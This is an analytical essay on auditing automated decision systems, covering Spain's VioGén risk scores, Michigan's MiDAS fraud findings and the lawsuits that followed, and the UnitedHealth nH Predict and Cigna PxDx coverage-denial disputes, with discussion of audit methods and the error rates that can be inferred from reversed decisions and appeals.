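Eticas first approached the ministry in 2018 and got a meeting only after a member of parliament intervened. Eticas offered to audit VioGén confidentially and for free, with access to the system. The ministry never accepted the offer, so in 2021 Eticas began what it calls an adversarial audit, in which an outsider examines a system without its operator's cooperation. It worked with the Ana Bella Foundation, a network of women who have survived domestic violence.

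Eticas had no VioGén scores, so it used a public judicial record of 1,000 women killed by partners or former partners. It selected the women killed from 2009 to 2019 in the regions that use VioGén, and kept only the 126 whose abuse someone had previously reported to the police. Eticas counted the 71 who had no protection order as false negatives. The other 55 were killed despite having one.

This method is weak because the software produces the score, but a judge decides whether to grant a protection order. Hemid had a low score and a restraining order, so the method would count her as protected. A woman whom the BBC calls Lina had a medium score, but a judge refused her an order three weeks before her death in 2025, so the method would count her as a false negative. Both deaths fall outside the years Eticas studied, but they show that whether a woman received an order is a poor guide to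 her score. Eticas acknowledges that its data captured the whole system, including judges' decisions. The 71 cases are evidence that women who had gone to the police did not get protection from the courts, but they can't show how often the software's score was at fault.

Eticas also found that, among the women killed, 48 of the 100 with children had orders, but only 6 of the 21 without children did. It concluded that women without children "were systematically assigned lower risk scores". The data do not support this, because they contained no scores and 21 women are too few for a firm conclusion. If three more of them had had orders, the share would have been 43%, close to the 48% for mothers. The gap is a good reason to look at the ministry's data, and Eticas says elsewhere in its report that such an audit is meant to provide reasons of this kind.

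Eticas learned more from published documents. According to the designer's thesis, the cut-offs were meant to keep false negatives low, but also to keep the number of women at each level in proportion to the resources available to protect them. A woman could therefore be rated "low risk" partly because the police had too few officers. Eticas's stronger claim, that the system gives only as many extreme ratings as the police have the resources to handle, is doubtful because the published cut-offs are fixed numbers and the number of women rated medium or above rose from about 3,000 in 2015 to almost 9,000 in 2021.

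Juan José López-Ossorio, who helped to design VioGén and heads the ministry's research on gender violence, dismissed the audit. "If you don't have access to the data, how can you interpret it?" he asked the BBC. This is a fair criticism of the 71 "false negatives", but the ministry had refused the access. He also feared that an outside audit could endanger the women in the system. That is a reason to require strict confidentiality from auditors, which Eticas had offered.

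Access to official records can let auditors find faults that an outsider could hardly detect, as happened in Catalonia. Prisons there use a program called RisCanvi to estimate whether inmates will reoffend. Eticas audited it with data from 2015, and one of the program's developers objected that the algorithm had changed substantially since then, Euronews (2024) reported. Another firm, Dribia, obtained justice ministry data for 2015 to 2020. It found no serious bias by age, gender or nationality, but the program missed one group, inmates under 30 who had been violent in prison and were likely to reoffend.

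### What different audits can find

Auditors can test a system on known data, compare its results across groups, examine its logs, or inspect its code and documents. These methods require different kinds of access and miss different faults.

| Audit | Access needed | What it can find | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Test on known data | The system's outputs, and cases whose true answer someone has established separately | How often the system is wrong, and on what kinds of case | How staff use it, and poor information in everyday cases |
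| Comparison across groups | Decisions and each person's group, plus true outcomes if the auditor wants to compare errors | Different treatment or error rates | Which decisions are wrong, and errors equally common in every group |
| Logs and overrides | Original and final results, times, and reviewers' reasons | Rubber-stamping, and the effects of workload | Whether a result that the reviewer accepted was right |
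| Code and documents | The program, its weights and records of its design | Faulty rules, missing factors and cut-offs set to fit a budget | How well the program works on real cases |

NIST's face recognition tests are of the first kind, and they work because NIST knows whose face is in each photograph. VioGén is harder to test this way because the outcome comes later and the police affect it. If a woman with an extreme rating comes to no harm, the rating may have been a false positive, or the police guarding her may have prevented an attack. An auditor with the ministry's records could partly solve this problem by comparing women just below a cut-off with women just above it. Under version 4.0, totals of 21.8 and 21.9 indicated almost the same danger but led to different risk levels. If the women above the cut-off suffered fewer attacks, the extra protection probably worked.

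An auditor could also use the logs to interpret the 95% figure. If officers raised the risk level less often at the end of a long shift, or in offices with many cases per officer, they were probably not judging each case on its merits. The auditor could then follow the women whose levels officers had left unchanged and count later attacks on them. This work would not require the algorithm's code, but it would require records that only the police have.

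Comparing groups is the most common approach in law, partly because it is cheap, but it gives the auditor a ratio without identifying the people to help. *Counterfactual, Per-Decision Bias Auditing for Automated Hiring* (Barach, 2026) proposes a way to identify them when software scores job applicants. The auditor enters an applicant's details, changes the ones that reveal sex, race or age to those of the favoured group, and scores the applicant again. If a rejection becomes an acceptance, the auditor flags the decision. This takes two queries per decision and no access to the code. Barach tested the method on a public dataset of incomes in place of hiring records. Reviewing the 5% of decisions that the method ranked highest uncovered 55% of the harmed people, compared with 6% when reviewers chose cases by group.

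These results are less impressive than they sound, because Barach defines a harmed person as someone whose result changes in the same test. The method also misses any revealing detail that the auditor doesn't think to change. Even so, it identifies particular files for a reviewer to reopen, which a ratio cannot do.

### Two laws that require checks

An audit does not correct anything unless somebody has to act on it. In Spain, the ministry abolished the negligible risk level in January 2025, after Eticas criticised it in 2022 and the New York Times did so in 2024. The timing suggests that the criticism may have had an effect, but officials said that the update had long been planned. Colorado and New York City have tried to make checks on algorithms compulsory.

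According to a legal summary on Mondaq, Colorado's SB 21-169 forbids insurers from using outside consumer data, or algorithms that rely on it, in a way that unfairly discriminates by race, sex, disability and several other characteristics. The law covers even algorithms that only inform a human decision. Each insurer must set up a risk management framework to determine whether its algorithms discriminate, and a company officer must attest that it has done so. The state's insurance commissioner can examine and investigate the algorithms.

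Responsibility is therefore clear on paper. The insurer looks for the problem, a named officer answers for the process, and a regulator can step in. But the insurer does the first check itself, and an attestation that a framework exists doesn't show that it finds anything. Much depends on how often the commissioner asks for the underlying data.

New York City's Local Law 144 requires a yearly independent audit of automated hiring tools. The auditor reports the share of each group that the tool selects, called the selection rate, and impact ratios, which compare those rates. If a tool selects 50% of men and 30% of women, the impact ratio for women is 0.6. Under a long-standing American rule of thumb, a ratio below 0.8 suggests discrimination.

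Independence is an advantage over Colorado's approach, but as Barach points out, an impact ratio does not identify the unfair decisions or the factors behind them. An employer with a ratio of 0.6 and 20,000 rejections doesn't know which files to reopen, and a rejected applicant can't tell whether hers is one of them. She still has to bring her own complaint or lawsuit. In *Mobley v. Workday*, a case about software that screens job applicants, a court has allowed a nationwide group claim of age discrimination to proceed at a preliminary stage.

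Both laws also address discrimination, which is only one kind of error. Suppose a hiring tool rejects half of the qualified men and half of the qualified women, and treats unqualified applicants of both sexes alike. If the same share of men and women are qualified, the tool's impact ratio is a perfect 1.0, even though it wrongly rejects half of all qualified applicants. Similarly, an insurer's program could wrongly refuse one valid claim in ten from every group without showing any disparity. Only a test on cases whose correct outcomes are known would reveal these errors.

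## Automated fraud findings in Michigan's unemployment insurance

Between October 2013 and August 2015, Michigan's Unemployment Insurance Agency used software to determine that people had committed benefit fraud, often without any employee reviewing the case. The agency later re-examined more than 62,000 of these findings and reversed 70%. This review provides an estimate of how often the decisions were wrong, which the face recognition and VioGén cases lack.

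The software was the Michigan Integrated Data Automated System, or MiDAS, which cost $47 million according to FOX 17 (2016), a local television station. The most detailed account of how it worked is in FindLaw's *Cahoo v. SAS Institute, Inc*, the text of a 2023 federal appeals court ruling. Most of its details come from the dissenting judge, who read disputed facts in the claimants' favour, as the law requires at that stage. But the majority also called the program "difficult to defend as a matter of policy".

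### How averaging created hidden income

A fraud investigation usually began either when a former employer objected to a claim or when MiDAS compared a person's benefits with the wages that employers had reported. The agency accepted employers' objections without question. People claimed benefits by the week, but the wage records covered whole quarters, so the software divided each quarter's wages evenly over its 13 weeks.

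Suppose a woman earns $1,300 a week for the first four weeks of a quarter, or $5,200 in total, and then loses her job. She claims benefits for the other nine weeks and truthfully reports that she earned nothing in them. The software spreads the $5,200 over all 13 weeks and gets $400 a week, so she appears to have hidden $400 in each of the nine weeks, or $3,600 in total. The average also understates her pay in the first four weeks by $3,600, but that doesn't help her because she wasn't claiming benefits then.

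Averaging does little harm to someone with steady pay throughout the quarter, but it gives wrong results for the people unemployment insurance is meant for, who lose or find a job partway through.

Australia's Robodebt scheme used a similar method, which spread a person's annual income evenly across the year's fortnights. A welfare recipient who had worked for only part of the year could therefore seem to owe money even if they had reported every payment correctly.

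### The questionnaire

Averaged wages can suggest that somebody was overpaid, but fraud also requires intent. MiDAS used a form to try to establish intent. The first question was whether the claimant had intentionally given false information. The second was "Why do you believe you were entitled to benefits?", and the claimant had to choose one of eight answers.

The software automatically made a finding of fraud if the claimant chose "I needed the money" or either of two answers saying that someone else had filed or certified the claim. Four other answers, such as not understanding how to report earnings, led to a demand for repayment without a finding of fraud. Only "Other" took the case out of the automatic process. The software ignored a "No" to the first question, and any written explanation unless the claimant had chosen "Other". The woman in the example above could therefore honestly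 deny lying, explain when she had worked, tick "I needed the money" and still be found guilty of fraud.

The agency had to receive the answers within ten calendar days of the mailing date, including time in the post. If it didn't, MiDAS recorded fraud. A later investigation by the US Department of Labor found that most of the automatic fraud findings came from a failure to respond. People may fail to respond because they are guilty, but also because they have moved house or don't understand what the form is about, since it never used the word "fraud".

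A person found to have committed fraud had to repay the benefits, plus a penalty of four times that amount and interest of 1% a month. If the woman in the example had received $300 a week for nine weeks and the agency treated all of it as overpaid, she would owe $2,700 for an honest mistake, but $13,500 before interest after a finding of fraud. The state could collect the debt by taking money from a person's wages or intercepting their tax refunds.

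### How many findings were wrong

The often-quoted 93% error rate for MiDAS comes from the agency's first review, in 2016, of 22,427 findings that the software had made by itself. Staff found no fraud in 20,965 of them, according to Michigan Building Trades' *Enhanced state reviews take second look at false unemployment claims* (2017). The system had flagged 53,633 cases, according to Michigan Public's *State review* (2016), so the agency's first review covered fewer than half of them.

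After pressure from Sander Levin, a Michigan congressman, the Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency widened its review to the remaining cases. It published the results in August 2017 in *Michigan's unemployment agency completes review of fraud determination cases*.

| Review | Findings re-examined | Share reversed |
|---|---|---|
| 2016, software alone | 22,427 | 93% |
| Final, software alone | 40,195 | 85% |
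| Final, software and then an investigator | 22,589 | 44% |
| Final, all cases | 62,784 | 70% |

The 85% figure is the better estimate for findings made without human involvement because it covers more of them. If the final count includes the first 22,427 cases, staff reversed about 74% of the others. The final review excluded 4,955 cases that had already gone through appeals.

Staff reversed 44% of the findings that an investigator had handled, about half the rate for findings made without one. This suggests that human involvement helped, although the cases that reached investigators may have differed from the rest. Even so, 44% is very high for accusations of fraud. By May 2017 staff had reversed 6,872 of these findings, and 72% of those reversals involved averaged wages, according to the Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency's *Unemployment Insurance Agency making progress in reviewing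 insurance fraud determinations* (2017). An investigator who relied on the averaged figures would have repeated the software's mistake.

### Whether a reversed finding means an innocent claimant

The agency's main defence was that in most of the reversed cases, people had received benefits they were not entitled to but had not intended to commit fraud. If so, the software had usually detected a real overpayment and wrongly classified it as fraud.

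This is hard to reconcile with the agency's figures from May, at least for the cases that investigators had handled. The Department of Labor had disallowed wage averaging, so staff reversed those findings unless the employer supplied wages for each week, and employers often didn't. In these cases, nobody had established that there was an overpayment.

The reversal rate is the share of fraud findings that the agency could not support when it looked again. Some of the claimants whose findings were reversed may have been hiding income, so the rate doesn't show what share of the accused were innocent. The agency still failed seriously, because it had imposed the fraud penalty without the evidence to justify it. The distinction between a mistake and fraud also matters to people who really were overpaid, because the penalty multiplied their debt by five.

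### Why the right of appeal protected so few

Under Michigan law, a claimant had 30 days after a fraud finding to ask the agency to reconsider. She could then appeal to an administrative law judge, an appeals commission and finally a state court. If she missed the first deadline, the finding became final.

People could miss the chance to appeal because they didn't know about the finding. MiDAS searched up to six years back, so many of the people it flagged had long since stopped claiming benefits. It sent letters to the last address in its database or put notices in online accounts. According to the dissent in *Cahoo*, the agency never mailed many of the letters, and the postal service returned thousands as undeliverable. The agency did not follow these up.

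Teddy Broe collected benefits in 2013. In July 2014 the agency found him ineligible, and his debt grew to more than $8,000 with penalties and interest. As the Michigan Supreme Court's *Bauserman v Unemployment Insurance Agency* (2022) recounts, Broe told the agency he had missed its messages because they went to an online account he no longer used. He appealed in April 2015, and the agency took his tax refunds in May. It first rejected his appeal as late, then reconsidered, decided in his favour in November and returned the money.

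A claimant who received the finding could still struggle to understand it. The agency sent her three letters in separate envelopes, and none mentioned the others. One accused her of deception, another explained why she was ineligible, and the third gave the amount she owed. She could call for more information, but the state auditor found that more than 90% of calls went unanswered. A second audit found that the agency needed to explain better why it was accusing people, according to FOX 17's *New state audit highlights state unemployment agency's alleged shortcomings* (2016).

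Appealing on time did not always protect people either. Grant Bauserman promptly contested a demand for $19,910 in December 2014. The hearing office sent his case back to the agency, which intercepted his tax refund the following June. In September 2015 the agency concluded that he had been entitled to his benefits and had hidden nothing, and it then returned what it had taken.

Judges were also overloaded. FOX 17's *State audit shows unemployment agency's computer failed* (2016) reported that the backlog of appeals passed 26,000 in April 2015, though it had begun to grow before MiDAS started. According to the dissent in *Cahoo*, claimants arrived at hearings without knowing what they had to disprove, because the records in MiDAS were not available there. The agency later began sending its reasons privately to the judges, and it took some judges who objected off fraud appeals. Northern Express,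 a regional weekly, reported that a claimant named Martin needed a year and a half to clear her name and learned the details of the accusation only at the end.

People who got a decision on appeal usually won. The state auditor found that judges upheld fraud in only 8% of appeals, according to Open Minds' *Michigan's Automated Unemployment Claims System Wrongly Accused At Least 20,000 Of Fraud* (2017). Open Minds calls this a 92% error rate, but the 92% is the share of appealed fraud findings that judges overturned.

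Few people appealed, as with denials of health insurance claims. The 4,955 cases resolved on appeal were about 7% of the total. Even if every appeal had succeeded, appeals would have corrected only about a tenth of the findings eventually reversed, so a × s in the earlier formula for uncorrected errors was at most about 0.1. The agency corrected the rest through its own reviews, which it did not finish until August 2017, two years after it switched off the automatic findings.

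### What people lost and what they got back

The agency had charged each of the four remaining plaintiffs in *Cahoo* between $6,962 and $34,475, plus interest. None of them had answered the questionnaire or appealed in time. Patti Cahoo discovered her debt on a credit report while preparing to file for bankruptcy. Kristin Mendyk learned of hers three years after the finding, when she applied for benefits again. By then the agency had garnished her wages and taken her tax refunds. Cahoo, Mendyk and Khadija Cole all went bankrupt. The debts must have made their finances worse, but they may not have been the only cause of the bankruptcies.

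Some people also faced prosecution. The state dropped some criminal charges in July 2017, shortly before it announced the final results, according to WKAR's *Michigan Reverses 70 Percent of Fraud Cases, To Refund $21M* (2017).

The agency said it would refund more than $20.8 million, an average of about $475 for each reversed finding. Many people were owed no refund because the agency had never collected their penalties. Of the reversals made by May 2017 in cases handled by investigators, only 13% required a refund. A refund also doesn't compensate someone for missed rent or a damaged credit record.

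Michigan's fund for penalties and interest in unemployment cases grew from a little over $3 million in 2011 to about $155 million in 2016, Michigan Public reported, and the legislature took $10 million from it to help balance the state budget. Some of this money came from people who had committed fraud. The growth doesn't show that anyone designed MiDAS to make false accusations, but the revenue did give the state less reason to look for them.

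### Who stopped it

Lawyers, journalists and federal officials challenged the system before the agency agreed to re-examine its findings. Stephen Geskey, a senior adviser at the agency, recommended abolishing the rules that turned questionnaire answers into fraud findings, according to the dissent in *Cahoo*. The agency's director, Sharon Moffett-Massey, refused. When the Department of Labor objected to automatic findings, she and Geskey argued that no federal rule prohibited them.

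The agency switched off automatic fraud findings in August 2015. It said it had discovered false positives, and denied that the federal investigation was the reason. In November the Department of Labor reported that the agency's practices broke federal law in six ways. The agency has said that since the change, trained staff have made every fraud determination and contacted the claimant or employer when they needed more information. In December 2016 the legislature approved a bill to write the reforms into law. The following month the state moved Moffett-Massey to special projects, the Associated Press (2017) reported.

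### The lawsuits

Bauserman sued the agency in September 2015, three weeks before it cancelled the finding against him. He and Broe argued that the state had taken their property without due process, which requires meaningful notice and a chance to be heard. They sought damages on top of the money they had already recovered.

A state appeals court first dismissed the claimants' lawsuit as filed too late, but the Michigan Supreme Court revived it in 2019, holding that the time limit ran from the seizure of property, not from the notice. This matters for anyone who learns of a decision only when their money is taken. In its *Supplemental Brief* (2021), the Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency argued that claimants could not sue for damages because other remedies were available and courts should not create a new one.

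In July 2022 the same court ruled 4–3 that people can seek damages from the state for violations of their constitutional rights unless another adequate remedy exists. Two dissenters thought only the legislature should create such a remedy. The third, Justice Elizabeth Clement, would have kept an older test that lets courts award damages in some cases, but she thought this case failed it. The majority had the better argument on the facts alleged, because an appeal could cancel a debt but could not compensate people for the harm they suffered while the agency held their money. The court had to assume the allegations were true, so it did not decide whether the agency had violated anyone's rights. Establishing that the plaintiffs could seek damages took almost seven years, and the case then went back to a lower court.

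*Cahoo*, the federal case, began in March 2017 with claims against three contractors and nineteen agency employees. In 2019 the appeals court held that, if the allegations were true, any reasonable official would have known it was unconstitutional to take benefits without prior notice and a hearing, even when a computer made the decision.

The plaintiffs did much worse once they had to prove their claims. The trial court refused to let them sue on behalf of everyone affected, partly because it would have to establish whether each person had received notice. This left four individuals with claims against two officials, Moffett-Massey and Geskey, while claims against two of the contractors continued separately.

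In 2023 the appeals court granted both officials qualified immunity. The majority emphasised that the agency had not cut off benefits that any of the four plaintiffs was still receiving. The agency had sent each of them notices and offered an appeal months or years before it collected any money, and no earlier case clearly established that this was inadequate. The court did not decide whether the notices were constitutional.

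The dissenting judge thought the harm occurred when MiDAS declared the women guilty and imposed the debt, so a later appeal could not make up for the lack of a fair hearing beforehand. This view is more realistic about how the system worked than that of the majority, who gave considerable weight to the months before collection. That time was of little use to someone who didn't know she had been accused.

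## Denials of medical coverage at UnitedHealth and Cigna

Michigan's agency eventually re-examined almost all of its fraud findings. Nobody has done the same for the denials that American health insurers issue with the help of software, so there is much less evidence about how many are wrong. UnitedHealth, the largest US health insurer, uses a program called nH Predict to estimate how long a patient will need care after leaving hospital. Cigna used one called PxDx to pick out claims in which the treatment did not match the diagnosis. Both companies say that doctors make the denials, but patients have sued both, claiming that the software does.

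### How a predicted stay can become a target

nH Predict deals with post-acute care, which is nursing or rehabilitation after a hospital stay. Its developer, naviHealth, has reviewed this care for UnitedHealth since July 2019 and has belonged to the company since May 2020. The patients are in Medicare Advantage plans, through which private insurers provide the benefits of Medicare, the federal programme that mainly covers people aged 65 and over. The software compares a new patient with a database of about six million others and estimates how many days of care she should need, according to HEALTH CARE un-covered's *No, the UnitedHealth AI-Denial Lawsuit Isn't New. Here's Where It Actually Stands*, an article in a newsletter critical of the industry. It also estimates how much she will recover and what help she will need at home.

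This forecast can help families plan for a patient's return home. A daughter who knows that her father will probably come home in 17 days can install a handrail and arrange for a nurse. But an average of past stays doesn't establish what a particular patient needs. Some past patients recovered unusually fast, others had complications, and some probably left because their insurer stopped paying.

The forecast becomes more dangerous if managers make it a target. According to HEALTH CARE un-covered, internal naviHealth documents set a 2023 goal of keeping stays within 1% of the predicted number of days, and staff who missed it risked discipline. For a predicted stay of 17 days, 1% is about four hours.

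The goal would still be strict if it applied to an average over many patients. A coordinator with 20 patients, each predicted to stay 17 days, could exceed the total of 340 days by only 3.4 days. One patient who stayed 30 days would put her 13 days over the total, so she would need other patients to leave earlier than predicted to meet the goal.

A target can also make the software look more accurate than it is. If staff end stays on the predicted day, the records will match the predictions even if patients were not ready to leave. If naviHealth then adds these stays to its database, the software will compare later patients with people who left too soon.

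### UnitedHealth's defence

UnitedHealth denies that nH Predict decides who gets care. According to UnitedHealth Group's *Defendants' Memorandum in Opposition to Plaintiffs' Motion to Compel Discovery Responses* (2026), about 2,000 naviHealth care coordinators, such as nurses and physical therapists, work with patients and nursing facilities and can approve care but not deny it. A coordinator who can't establish that care is medically necessary refers the case to one of about 122 medical directors, all physicians. The director examines the patient's clinical information and applies Medicare's criteria, without relying on nH Predict. Coordinators use the software to plan discharges and to help choose when to review whether a patient still qualifies for care.

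If this is accurate, nH Predict is a decision-support tool and a doctor must make every denial, a protection that many people in Michigan lacked. But the software can still affect who loses coverage, because it influences when staff review whether a patient should keep it. Each review is another chance for a mistake. If doctors wrongly ended coverage in 5% of reviews, a patient who needed care through four reviews would have a 19% chance of losing coverage too soon. A 1% goal would also give coordinators a reason to refer patients who were about to exceed their predicted stay.

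There is some evidence that the predictions reached the people who assessed coverage. Ross and Herman, who investigated naviHealth for the health news site STAT in 2023, described a patient named Walter for whom the algorithm had suggested a short stay. naviHealth repeatedly referred to its predictions in its assessments of whether she met the coverage requirements. That doesn't prove the predictions caused her denial, but it makes it harder to believe that they were only for planning.

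An auditor could use UnitedHealth's own records to test its defence, without seeing the software's code. The auditor could compare thousands of patients who were in the same condition on the same day of their stays but had different predicted lengths of stay, such as 12 days and 20 days. If medical directors ignore the predictions, patients with shorter predicted stays should be as likely to keep their coverage as those with longer ones.

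### *Estate of Lokken v. UnitedHealth*

Gene Lokken, a 91-year-old man from Wisconsin, fractured his leg and ankle in the spring of 2022. UnitedHealth paid for about 19 days of rehabilitation and then stopped. His family paid for nearly a year of further care, until he died. His estate leads a lawsuit filed in federal court in Minnesota in November 2023.

*Plaintiffs' Motion to Compel Discovery Responses and Production of Documents* (Riebel, Asp, Morbey and colleagues, 2026) alleges that UnitedHealth cut off other patients after similarly short periods. Darlene Buckner lost coverage after about eight days, and Frank Perry lost it during four admissions. UnitedHealth refused to pay for any post-acute care for William Hull. The patients' lawyers say the company treats nH Predict's recommendations as binding and disciplines or dismisses employees who depart from them. The court has not yet decided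 whether these allegations are true.

On 13 February 2025 Judge John Tunheim dismissed most of the claims because federal Medicare law overrides them. He let two continue, for breach of contract and breach of the implied duty of good faith. UnitedHealth's policy documents said that "clinical services staff" and "physicians" would make claim decisions, so the patients can argue that the company broke this promise by using software instead. In June he confirmed that the contract claims cover only breaches of those documents.

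The ruling lets the case proceed but limits what it can establish. If the patients win, they will have shown that UnitedHealth did not decide claims the way it promised, not that they needed more care. The argument would not help a patient whose denial was reviewed by a doctor but medically wrong.

UnitedHealth then asked to limit the first stage of evidence-gathering to whether it had used nH Predict in place of physicians in the named patients' cases. The court refused. In the U.S. District Court for the District of Minnesota's *Order* (2026) of 9 March, a magistrate judge told the company to hand over much more:

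- policies and training materials for nursing-facility claims, going back to January 2017
- documents on how nH Predict works and whether its designers meant it to replace doctors' decisions
- projected savings on post-acute claims from the purchase of naviHealth
- performance and disciplinary records of the coordinators and medical directors who make recommendations on post-acute care
- records of UnitedHealth's internal AI Review Board concerning nH Predict.

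UnitedHealth must also identify the coordinators and medical directors involved in denials for 300 potential class members, according to a summary by the law firm ArentFox Schiff, *Federal Court Orders Broad Discovery Against UHC in AI Coverage Denial Lawsuit*.

The company did not have to produce the software's source code or the data, rules and medical guidelines behind it. This will make it hard for the patients to test how accurate the predictions are. But the dispute is mainly about what staff did with the predictions, and disciplinary records are probably better evidence of that than code.

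The case is moving slowly. The court postponed UnitedHealth's deadline for handing over the documents from 30 March to 29 April (Hilton, *Judge gives UnitedHealth until April 29 to hand over AI claim denial docs*) and granted another extension in May. The patients have until 31 December 2026 to ask the court to let them represent everyone affected. The case should be ready for trial around 6 December 2027 (U.S. District Court for the District of Minnesota, *Order Amending Pretrial Scheduling Order*, 2026).

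In the latest dispute, the patients argue that members overpaid for their insurance because they bought reviews by clinicians and got software instead. This theory would let them claim damages without proving that each person needed more care. On 10 August 2026 UnitedHealth asked to add a defence under the filed-rate doctrine, which generally prevents courts from second-guessing prices that a regulator has approved. The patients replied in *Plaintiffs' Memorandum of Law in Opposition to Defendants' Motion for Leave* (2026) that the company had known about their theory since 2023 and made its request more than a year late.

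### Whether software caused the rise in denials

In October 2024 the majority staff of a US Senate investigations subcommittee reported that UnitedHealth's denial rate for post-acute care had risen from 8.7% in 2019 to 22.7% in 2022. Its denial rate for skilled nursing homes increased ninefold. The subcommittee linked the increases to nH Predict, according to a document published by the North Dakota Legislature (2025).

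The timing supports this explanation but doesn't isolate the effect of the software. When naviHealth took over the reviews in July 2019, UnitedHealth got new reviewers, procedures and software at once. A new contractor with instructions to cut costs could have denied more care even without nH Predict. The pandemic also changed who went into hospital and where they went afterwards.

Later federal figures suggest that the software isn't the only cause of denials. The inspector general of the US health department examined decisions by 19 Medicare Advantage companies in June 2024. Becker's reported in *Feds shed light on Medicare Advantage post-acute care denials* that naviHealth denied 73% of requests for long-term acute care hospitals and 68% for rehabilitation hospitals. Those rates were higher than for other contractors or for insurers that handled requests themselves. UnitedHealth says naviHealth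 doesn't use nH Predict for either kind of hospital, and if that's true, something else caused the high rates.

HHS OIG's *Medicare Advantage Organizations Overturned Nearly All Appealed Prior Authorization Denials* (2026) reported that naviHealth denied 14% of requests for admission to skilled nursing facilities, compared with 11% when insurers reviewed requests internally and 9% at other contractors. These figures cover admissions, although critics often cite them as evidence against nH Predict, software criticized mainly for cutting stays short. UnitedHealth says that in May 2023 coordinators stopped using the software for any part of prior authorization, the approval an insurer requires before treatment.

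One likely cause is that Medicare pays these plans a fixed monthly amount for each member, so they keep more of it if they pay for less care. The inspector general found that for-profit plans were more likely than non-profit plans to refuse admission to a nursing facility, according to the Medicare Rights Center's *Medicare Advantage Plans Often Inappropriately Deny Access to Skilled Nursing Care*. One would expect this gap if profit affected decisions, although non-profit plans may have different members.

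Comparing denial rates before and after the change in May 2023 is one way to measure the software's effect. If naviHealth stopped using nH Predict for prior authorization but kept the same staff and rules, a sudden fall in the denial rate for similar requests would suggest that the software had been raising it. If the rate stayed the same, banning the software would probably do little for patients seeking admission.

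### Cigna's batches of denials

PxDx, named after the medical abbreviations for procedure and diagnosis, is a simpler system. After a patient has had a test or treatment, the software checks whether the procedure on the claim is on a list of those Cigna accepts for the patient's diagnosis. If it isn't, the software puts the claim in a batch for a doctor to deny.

In 2023 the news organisation ProPublica reported that Cigna's doctors had denied about 300,000 claims in this way over two months, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each. A doctor cannot open a patient's file in that time, let alone read it. If these figures are right, the software made the decisions and the doctors approved them without review.

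Cigna replied that PxDx only matches codes, and that it speeds up payment to doctors for common, inexpensive procedures. The company also said that the review takes place after treatment, so it does not deny anyone care. This is true of the treatment already given, but a denial can leave the patient with an unexpected bill, and the patient may then avoid the next test.

The better argument for PxDx is that some claims don't need a doctor's judgment. If a plan clearly excludes a test for a certain diagnosis and the clinic entered the right code, a doctor who read the whole file would also deny the claim. But a doctor who looks only at the mismatch between test and diagnosis won't notice if the clinic entered the wrong code, the patient has a second condition that justifies the test, or Cigna's list is out of date.

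Even a short review would have been much more expensive. At two minutes per claim, reviewing 300,000 claims would have taken 10,000 hours, or about 30 doctors working full time for the two months. Cigna could instead have described the denials as automatic and paid doctors to check a random sample thoroughly. Unlike a signature on every denial, those checks would have shown which entries on the list were causing errors.

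Cigna members are suing the company in federal court in California. On 30 October 2026 they asked the court to approve a class of 3 million people, arguing that a class action is the only realistic way to handle the case (Hoff, 2026, *Cigna Patients Seek Hefty Class In Cigna Auto Denials Suit*). Their argument has merit, since few people would sue separately over the price of a routine test. In Michigan, a class action failed partly because it required establishing what notice each person had received. The Cigna members may be in a stronger position if they can show that doctors handled all the claims in the same way.

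### The "90% error rate"

The often-cited 90% error rate for nH Predict is an allegation in the *Lokken* complaint. HEALTH CARE un-covered explains that, according to the complaint, about 90% of the denials patients appealed were reversed, but only about 0.2% of patients appealed.

We can infer almost nothing from these numbers about the denials that patients did not appeal. Out of 100,000 denials, 200 patients would appeal and 180 would win. Assuming every appeal was decided correctly, the overall error rate could be anywhere from 0.18%, if all the unappealed denials were correct, to 99.98%, if they were all wrong.

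Strong cases are more likely to reach appeal, so the success rate of appeals probably exaggerates the share of denials that were wrong. An insurer may also reverse a denial when the first reviewer made no mistake, because the patient's doctor sent a missing document or because the insurer decided that the claim wasn't worth fighting over.

The 0.2% figure also looks too low for Medicare Advantage. *Medicare Advantage Insurers Made Nearly 53 Million Prior Authorization Determinations in 2024*, an analysis by the health policy research organisation KFF, found that patients or their doctors appealed 11.5% of prior authorization denials that year, and that insurers fully or partly reversed 80.7% of the denials appealed. Insurers therefore reversed roughly 380,000 of 4.1 million denials, or about 9%. This 9% is more useful than the 90% figure because it gives a rough minimum for the share of denials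 that did not hold up.

The true share may be well above that minimum. According to the Medicare Rights Center, an earlier federal investigation found that patients appealed only 1% of denials and won 75% of those appeals. The success rate later rose slightly as more people appealed, whereas it should have fallen if only the strongest cases had been appealed before. The comparison is rough because insurers and their rules changed, but it suggests that many people who accept a denial would win if they appealed.

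To find the true error rate, researchers would have to draw a random sample of denials, including unappealed ones, and ask independent doctors to judge each case without seeing the software's prediction or the original decision. A sample of 400 would estimate the rate to within about five percentage points. To measure how much nH Predict contributed, researchers would also need each patient's prediction and a comparison group whose reviewers had not used the software.

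For a 2022 report, the inspector general's reviewers examined case files from a sample of prior authorization denials issued during one week in June 2019. They found that 13% of the denied requests met Medicare's coverage rules. The sample came from many insurers and predates naviHealth's work for UnitedHealth, so this is not an error rate for nH Predict. But it shows that an error rate can be far from the share of appeals that succeed. The inspector general now plans to review a sample of files on post-acute care, according to TechTarget's *Top Medicare Advantage plans deny up to 80% of rehab requests*.

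### Denials and appeals across insurers

A newer KFF analysis covers 14 insurers in 2025. It includes marketplace plans, which people buy under the Affordable Care Act, usually because they don't have insurance through an employer or the government. The denial rates below come from MedCity News' *KFF: Insurers Denied 12%-18% of Prior Authorization Requests in 2025* (2026), and the appeal results come from Becker's *Where prior authorization stands — and where data still falls short*.

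| Plans and requests | Share denied | Share of denials appealed | Share of appeals that succeeded |
|---|---|---|---|
| Medicare Advantage, all prior authorization, 2024 | 7.7% | 11.5% | 80.7% |
| Medicare Advantage, standard requests, 2025 | 12% | Few | 67% |
| Marketplace, standard requests, 2025 | 18% | Few | 43% |
| Medicare Advantage, nursing-facility admission, June 2024 | 12% | 18% | 95% |

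The Medicare Advantage denial rates of 7.7% for 2024 and 12% for 2025 can't be compared directly, because the 2025 figure covers fewer insurers and leaves out urgent requests. Denial rates also depend on which services need approval. Traditional Medicare, which the government runs itself, denied 22.9% of prior authorization requests in 2024, but it requires approval for very few services.

Marketplace members win a smaller share of their appeals than Medicare Advantage members do. Marketplace insurers may make fewer mistakes, they may be less willing to reverse a denial, or their members may appeal weaker cases.

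The most worrying figures are for nursing facilities, where UnitedHealth reversed 99.7% of its denials when patients appealed, according to Becker's. An appeal that almost always succeeds hardly tests whether the patient qualifies. In practice, the first denial separates patients who will appeal from those who won't, and UnitedHealth saves money on the second group whether or not they needed the care. This would be true even without software.

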